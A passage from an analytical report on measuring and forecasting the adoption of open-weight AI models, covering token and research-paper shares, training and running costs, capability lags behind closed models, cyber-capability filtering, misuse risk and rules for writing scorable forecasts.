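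Token counts are closer to actual use than downloads are. Among the ten most used open models on OpenRouter each month, the Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months. Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 that had 27% of these tokens by January, without a matching rise in downloads. Llama no longer had any of these tokens, yet Meta ranked second by downloads, and Llama's cumulative downloads grew by 152 million between September 2025 and March 2026.

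Scientists' choices are another source of evidence. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for the names of AI models, then used trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one, which left about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin treats papers that use a single family of models as the best evidence of what researchers prefer, because a paper comparing several families will include both open and closed ones regardless of preference.

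In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of the single-family papers used an open-weight family. The share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%. Qwen accounted for 22.0% of the papers, half of the open-weight total. Llama's share fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%.

Dunivin does not think this reflects a commitment to open science. Chinese institutions produced about a quarter of the 2026 papers that used a single model family, but accounted for 44% of the growth in open-weight use since 2023. Dunivin estimates that, after adjusting for other differences, 37.1% of papers with a Chinese affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. The count of open-weight use may be slightly too high because it treats whole model families as open or closed, and Alibaba sells some Qwen models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through its own service.

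The table lists these results beside the figures from OpenRouter and Vercel. Counts of downloads and derivatives can't measure the open models' share of all AI use, because nobody can download a closed model.

| Measure | Open-weight share | Leading open family | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads up to March 2026 | not measurable | Qwen, 46% of open downloads | 23% |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | not measurable | Qwen, 69% | 11% |
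| OpenRouter tokens, top open models, January 2026 | not measured | DeepSeek, 31% | 0% |
| OpenRouter tokens, November 2026 | 78% | | |
| OpenRouter spending, November 2026 | just over 25% | | |
| Vercel tokens, August 2026 | 56% | | |
| Vercel spending, August 2026 | 14% | | |
| Papers using one family, first half of 2026 | 44% | Qwen, 22% of papers | 9% |
| Papers using several families, first half of 2026 | 87% include one | Qwen, 62% of papers | 41% |

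A forecast that open models would handle half of AI use by the end of 2026 would be right if use is measured by tokens on either marketplace, slightly too high if measured by research papers, and far too high if measured by spending.

Most of the difference between tokens and spending comes from price. Björkegren cites two studies that found open models 70% to 90% cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. The price gap on Vercel is roughly similar, though it isn't adjusted for ability. The difference may narrow as open models approach the frontier. Willison reported that Moonshot charged the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol, and half as much as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5.

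In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert forecast that open models would win a growing share of paid use for repetitive automated tasks. The rise in open models' token use on OpenRouter fits that forecast, but the totals don't separate repetitive tasks from other uses.

### What companies planned and what they did

In March 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a survey of 70 business leaders about their plans for generative AI. It reported that 46% of them preferred or strongly preferred open models, and that some companies were aiming for an even split between open and closed models, compared with about 20% open in 2023. The firm stood to gain if companies followed these plans because it had invested in Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, though it had also invested in OpenAI.

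Companies did not quickly reach an even split between open and closed models. Menlo Ventures, which has the opposite interest as an investor in Anthropic, estimated that open models handled 13% of companies' AI work in mid-2025, down from 19% six months before. Even on OpenRouter, closed models still had close to 80% of tokens in mid-2025, the same share that Andreessen Horowitz had given for 2023.

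Like the Windows Vista and desktop Linux surveys, this one recorded interest, and many of the leaders said they would use open models more once those models performed as well as closed ones. Token usage on OpenRouter and Vercel did shift heavily towards open models in 2026, as their lag behind closed models on the main indexes shrank to a few months. But these marketplaces mostly serve developers, so their customers may not resemble the large companies in the survey.

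There is better evidence that American companies have adopted Chinese models in particular. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The report says companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs consider the use of these models a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work, so they had reason to look for prominent examples. The examples show that large companies use Chinese models, but not how much of their AI work relies on them.

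### What bond yields might imply

Economists can also sometimes infer investors' forecasts from prices. In theory, long-term interest rates rise when people expect either enormous growth or catastrophe, because both make saving for the distant future less worthwhile. Björkegren used this idea to study how US government bond yields moved around the dates of 47 AI model releases (23 open and 24 closed) between late 2022 and 2025.

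Björkegren compared yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open release. Across all releases, the change was close to zero. Corporate bonds moved similarly. The difference between open and closed releases did not depend noticeably on how good the model was or on whether its developer was Chinese.

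Investors may think open releases make extreme outcomes more likely and closed releases make them less likely. Björkegren also suggests that investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI across more companies, or expect those companies to borrow more to build their own computing systems. The underlying technology is similar, so technology alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

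The evidence is thin. Each of the 47 windows covers 31 trading days, so the average trading day in the period fell within about two of them, and Björkegren had to separate their effects statistically. The difference between open and closed releases held up in most of the checks, but the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. The method also assumes that the timing of releases doesn't coincide with other market news. Even if the pattern is real, it can't be scored like a forecast about Llama or o1, because it doesn't include a date or level of adoption.

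## Forecasting how widely near-frontier AI capabilities will spread

Forecasting how widely a near-frontier AI capability will spread requires predicting when an open-weight model will reach that capability, who will be able to afford to run it, how many people will choose it over a closed service, and what they will use it for. The record of forecasts about open source software helps mainly with predicting how many people will choose the open product.

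| Question | What to measure | What past software forecasts offer |
|---|---|---|
| When will an open-weight model reach the capability? | Capability lag, in months | Little, because few of them predicted when an open product would match a proprietary one |
| Who can afford to run it? | Cost per task, or price of the hardware | Almost nothing, because the software ran on ordinary computers |
| How many people choose it? | Share of tokens, spending or users | Two decades of scored forecasts |
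| What do they use it for? | Tasks or incidents counted | Little, because most forecasts were about totals |

These questions need separate answers because a low market share doesn't mean that a capability is hard to obtain. In 2008, nearly anyone with a PC could have installed desktop Linux for free, yet web surveys found it on fewer than 1% of desktops.

The difference matters most for misuse, which takes only a few users. The owner of a closed model can refuse a request or ban an account, so someone planning an attack has a reason to prefer an open-weight model, even one that most customers don't use. An open-weight model with 2% of the market could still be the one most attackers use. Some attacks don't need a near-frontier model. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and found that the harmful campaigns it studied took relatively little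 computing power to launch.

How people use open-weight models is the hardest of the four to forecast, because nobody has good data on it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can't observe how people use a model once its weights are public. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, helped write the framework.

### Who can afford to run a near-frontier model

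Developers can spread a capability by releasing weights, and rivals can also train their own equivalent. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled how the cost of doing so falls. In their model, a developer who spends i dollars on computing for training gets a model with performance

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time as chips get cheaper and training methods get better. A given level of performance therefore costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect, so the biggest spenders move ahead at the same time.

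The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For general AI models, Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train to a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. If both trends held, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $12 million in a year and $1.4 million in two.

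The performance effect helps explain why open-weight models can keep improving without overtaking closed ones. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders' advantage to shrink only on tasks with a performance ceiling, such as recognising handwritten digits, because further spending brings almost no improvement near that ceiling.

Releasing a model's weights spares everyone else the cost of training it, but running it can still be expensive. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). At one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of 88 of the best gaming graphics cards, which hold 32 gigabytes each. At just under $2,500 per card, the cards would cost about $220,000, not including the rest of the machine or the electricity.

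Few people need to spend that much, because hosting companies run the largest open models and charge by the token. Others can wait for a smaller model to catch up. In 2025 Epoch AI found that one gaming card could run models as good as the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% just over seven months earlier. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so small models may lag further behind in real work.

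Models that fit on a single card or server still trailed the leader by a wide margin in 2026. In September, the best single-card model was 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and the best single-server model was 10 points below, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). solresol, a blogger who admits to a poor forecasting record, says a capability usually appears first in specialist systems, then in closed general models, open-weight models, cheap services, home graphics cards and finally office computers.

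### A worked forecast

Suppose a closed model first showed a new capability on December 1, 2026. The table applies several lags to that date. The three-month lag is Raschka's figure for the best open model on an overall index, and the seven-month lag is the upper end of Barry's estimate for hacking tasks.

| Event | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches it, at the overall lag | 3 months | March 1, 2027 |
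| An open-weight model matches it, at the cybersecurity lag | 7 months | July 1, 2027 |
| An open-weight model matches it, at the lag on private tests | 8 to 10 months | August to October 2027 |
| A model on one gaming card matches it, at Epoch AI's 2025 lag | 6 to 12 months | June to December 2027 |
| A model on one gaming card matches it, at the lag implied by Osman's forecast | 22 to 25 months | October 2028 to January 2029 |

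The last row comes from a talk by the engineer Ahmad Osman, reported by AI Engineer (2026). Osman predicted that a 32-gigabyte gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and called the estimate conservative. On AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released between November 2025 and February 2026. Osman's forecast therefore implies that a gaming card would run a model that matches those closed models at hacking 22 to 25 months after their release.

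These lags apply only if someone releases a suitable model, since researchers can measure a lag only after a release. A forecaster could allow for this by assigning a 10% chance that nobody releases one. Open models' lags have recently ranged from about two months, for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out, to about ten months on private tests. If the forecaster treats every lag in that range as equally likely, the chance that an open-weight model will have matched the capability is 11% by March 1, 56% by July 1 and 90% by October 1, 2027.

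Cost should fall over the same period. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 in December 2026 would cost between $100 and $200 a year later.

The number of people who will choose open models is much harder to forecast. The simplest starting point is no change from late November 2026, when open-weight models had 78% of OpenRouter's tokens and about 25% of spending there. The table widens each figure by two kinds of past error. One is from Pingdom's forecast of Chrome's share a year ahead, which missed by 13 points. The other is how far the measure itself recently moved, which was 47 points in a year for tokens and about 21 points in 16 months for spending.

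| Open-weight share on OpenRouter, December 2027 | No change | Widened by 13 points | Widened by its own recent movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 78% | 65% to 91% | 31% to 100% |
| Spending | 25% | 12% to 38% | 4% to 46% |

The wider ranges reflect the uncertainty better, because a forecaster who assumed no change last time would have missed by that much. They are also too wide to help most companies choose a supplier. Forecasts for several years ahead would need even wider ranges. Gartner and IDC missed Android's share by 17 to 57 percentage points when forecasting three to five years ahead, and a range that allowed for errors that large would cover almost any outcome for AI in 2031.

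Availability is therefore easier to forecast than adoption. The dates on which open models might match the hypothetical capability span about eight months, while their share of tokens could be anywhere from a third to 100%. The availability forecast is also more useful for assessing misuse, because an attacker could download an open model even if open models took only 4% of spending.

### Capabilities can spread unevenly

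A single figure for the lag behind the frontier can hide large differences between skills, and developers can create these differences deliberately. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. On Moonshot's own test of attacks on real software vulnerabilities, the unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the released version on 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

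The filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But Moonshot acknowledged that it remained behind the best closed models at hacking.

Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capability, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). The scores are consistent with that policy. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7% of the tasks on Moonshot's test, so the unfiltered Kimi would have set a record for open models, while the released version did not. But this also shows how little one company's restraint can achieve, because anyone who wanted a more capable hacking model than the released Kimi could use DeepSeek's.

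Gaps like this can also arise without any announced filtering. Moonshot's K3, released in July, came close to the leading closed models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in tests of cybersecurity and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. A forecast based on the popular benchmarks would have overestimated K3's hacking ability by months.

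An attacker may be able to undo some filtering. Tse and colleagues cite research in which malicious fine-tuning of open-weight models enabled dangerous uses, and one person's altered copy can then reach many others. They add that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates this risk among well-resourced attackers. But computing cost may limit attackers less than that suggests. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, using at most several thousand dollars of computing. Epoch AI's researchers had expertise that many would-be attackers lack, so skill may now be a bigger obstacle than money.

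### Where the comparison with software holds

Whether the adoption record for software applies to AI depends on several premises. The most secure is that copying is nearly free, as it is for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them after releasing them.

Licences limit copying somewhat. Moonshot released K3 under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Such terms probably affect large companies, which have lawyers and something to lose, more than anyone planning harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

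Cloud hosting made open source databases easier to adopt, and it does the same for open models that are too big for most customers' machines. As critics point out, any commercial host can raise its prices or withdraw a model, but the customer can then run the same weights on another host, which a closed model's customer can't do.

Hosting hasn't removed all the difficulty of using open models. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production, meaning use in a finished product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The developers' most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure or computing, named by 27%, while 17% said the models did not perform well enough. As with Linux, surveys of who has tried the open product give a higher figure than surveys of who depends on it.

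Companies also fund open models for their own reasons, as IBM and others did with Linux. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. In *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, peteridah, a former Unix administrator who later worked at Red Hat, explains that Nvidia benefits because every company that runs its own model needs chips. The essay describes Microsoft's change of mind about Linux as a switch of "tollbooth", from charging for Windows to charging for Azure.

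Commercial support for open models can end when a company's interests change, as Meta showed by keeping Muse Spark closed. So far other developers have replaced those that withdrew, and Chinese companies had overtaken Meta before Muse Spark appeared. A forecast of supply should therefore depend much more on how many companies have a reason to release open models than on what any one company promises.

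### Where it breaks down

Training cost is the most obvious difference. Volunteers could improve Linux in their spare time on their own computers, but nobody trains a near-frontier model that way. Tan, Vincent and colleagues observed in *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) that well-funded private companies had trained all the strongest and most used open models. In May 2025 the small version of Llama 3.1 had 6 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, and 29,000 for one of the fully open OLMo 2 models.

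Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways labs with less computing power can keep up: improving their methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' innovations, and using the leaders' models, for example to generate training data. The last two depend on the closed labs, so open models might fall further behind if those labs published less and blocked rivals from collecting their models' answers. According to peteridah, a White House official accused Moonshot of copying answers from Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale to build K3, and the Treasury secretary threatened Chinese firms with sanctions over the practice.

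Each use of an AI model also costs money, whereas a second hour of using Linux costs only electricity. As peteridah points out, the model may be free, but the hardware to run it isn't. Prices have fallen quickly, but in August 2026 DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the previous level, which Mozilla called the first increase in an open model's list price. Closed models also cost money to run, so this cost reduces open models' price advantage but doesn't eliminate it. It limits heavy users much more than someone who needs a model for one task.

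Browsers and servers took years to spread, while a generation of AI models lasts months. A model may be obsolete before it reaches half its potential users, so a curve fitted to its early growth is of little use. Rapid turnover matters less when forecasting the share of open models, which depends on their combined use. It hardly affects forecasts of access, because people can keep using an open model for what it already does after newer models come out.

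Switching between AI models is also easier than switching operating systems. Moving an office from Windows to Linux meant retraining staff and replacing programs, but on a marketplace such as OpenRouter, a developer can often change models by altering one line of code. This removes much of what kept desktop Linux small, so its 1% share is a poor guide to how many people will choose open models. But a better or cheaper closed model could win the same customers back just as quickly. Large companies have more to check before they switch. Mozilla found that closed services usually come with security and privacy certifications, which companies using open models have to arrange themselves.

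The last difference is that developers and governments can stop the release of future open models, because people who already have a model's weights usually can't build its successor. By 2000, nobody could have stopped people from releasing new versions of Linux.

One developer's refusal to release a model is seldom enough to keep a dangerous capability from spreading. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. Suppose five developers could release a model with some dangerous capability, and each has an 80% chance of withholding it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five withhold it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the capability becomes public in about two cases out of three.

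Government action could make those decisions far from independent. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. A single order from the Chinese government could therefore affect most of the widely used open-weight models. China's president, Xi Jinping, called for more open source AI in July 2026. But in October, China proposed banning exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI, according to InternetUA, which cited Reuters. It isn't clear whether the proposal would cover the weights of a general-purpose model that can also write such software.

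The United States has been less decisive. According to Mozilla, it debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking ability did not yet cover open models. A forecaster can't derive the chance of a ban from past market shares, so they have to estimate it separately and state that estimate openly.

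### Is an open model a public good?

Tan and colleagues argue that open source AI will not become a public good as comparable software did. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from using it. Model weights meet that description fairly well, but the chips, electricity and engineers needed to run them don't. Tan and colleagues compare an open model to a free library so large that readers must hire a private guide to find a book. They want governments to pay for shared computing and for institutions that maintain and host models.

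They also reply to two arguments that this is unnecessary. The first is that open models will eventually win, and they answer that these models depend on companies that could change their plans. The second is that open models with commercial hosting already work, and they answer that this hosting may not remain available.

Open models have since become the majority of traffic on OpenRouter, which Tan and colleagues' 2025 figures gave little reason to expect, but this traffic goes through commercial hosts and to models from a small number of companies. The argument is strongest for users who need a model constantly and can't pay, such as a school or a public hospital in a poor country. It offers little reassurance about misuse, because a computing bill that keeps a school from using a model all day may be trivial for a criminal group that needs it for an afternoon.

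### Scenarios that leave out open models

Forecasters also disagree about how much a lag of a few months matters. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* criticises several detailed stories about the coming years. The best known, *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a race between leading American and Chinese labs towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, but barely mentions open source. The critic argues that if open models stay a year behind, any capability that frightens the labs in the story in February 2028 will be available to nearly anyone by February 2029. At today's lags, it would be available between May and September 2028.

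Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the story's open models would not be good enough to build a deadly virus on their own before 2028, and that few groups want one. Kokotajlo would be much more concerned by evidence of about ten groups that had the motive and lacked only the expertise. Market share data would not reveal such groups, since ten would be far too few to appear in any survey of adoption.

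For later years, Kokotajlo argued that even a one-year lead for closed models would make open models irrelevant, because closed models would be improving so fast. If a terrorist group used an older open model, he thought, superintelligent systems would find the group or limit the damage. He was not confident of this, and the critic asked for evidence that a year's lead would matter so much.

How widely near-frontier capabilities will spread depends heavily on the speed of progress. Using data from the evaluator METR, Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. By these estimates, a closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as an open one can. If the doubling time shrank to one month and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the closed model could handle tasks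 about 21 times as long.

A lead helps prevent harm only if the people who have it use it to defend everyone else. Pilz and colleagues think leading developers could build tools that find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but warn that biotechnology may favour attackers even against better models. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The critic of *AI 2027* therefore seems right that a scenario should say what happens to open models, even if its writers expect them to matter little.

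### How to write a forecast that can be scored

Osman's prediction about gaming cards is better than most because it specifies the hardware and an approximate date. But Osman doesn't name a test for whether a model is as capable as GLM-5.2, or say how likely the prediction is to come true. Five rules would make such forecasts easier to check.

A forecast should specify what it measures, because "open models will catch up" could refer to coding, hacking or an overall index, and "most AI use" could refer to tokens or spending. It should also name the publisher of the figures, the version of the index and the market covered. A forecast of misuse should use a measure such as the number of confirmed attacks, because a share of tokens doesn't measure misuse.

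A forecast should give a date, because "within a few years" can never be proved wrong. It should also say whether that is the date a company starts selling access to a model or the date it publishes the weights. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, these were 12 days apart.

A forecast should set a threshold. At the beginning of December 2026, the best closed model scored 368 on version 1 of Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. A forecaster could predict that an open-weight model will score at least 368, which readers could check in a minute. The forecaster should also publish the latest figure so that readers can compare the prediction with a forecast of no change.

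A forecast should state a probability. Under the assumptions of the worked forecast, someone might give a 55% chance that an open-weight model reaches 368 by July 1, 2027. With squared-error scoring, that forecast would score 0.20 if it came true and 0.30 if it didn't, so one result would show little about the forecaster's skill, while twenty such forecasts would show much more.

**Forecasts should leave room for unknown entrants.** A capability forecast can do this by counting models from any developer. A forecast of companies' shares needs a line for developers not yet on the list, with all lines adding up to 100%. How much to reserve depends on how easily newcomers can enter. Even 3% to 5% was too much in the smartphone forecasts for 2015, but AI customers can switch far more easily than phone makers and app developers could. A forecaster who in November 2025 had divided the tokens of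 OpenRouter's ten most used open models among the existing leaders would have left nothing for Xiaomi, whose new model had 27% of those tokens by January.
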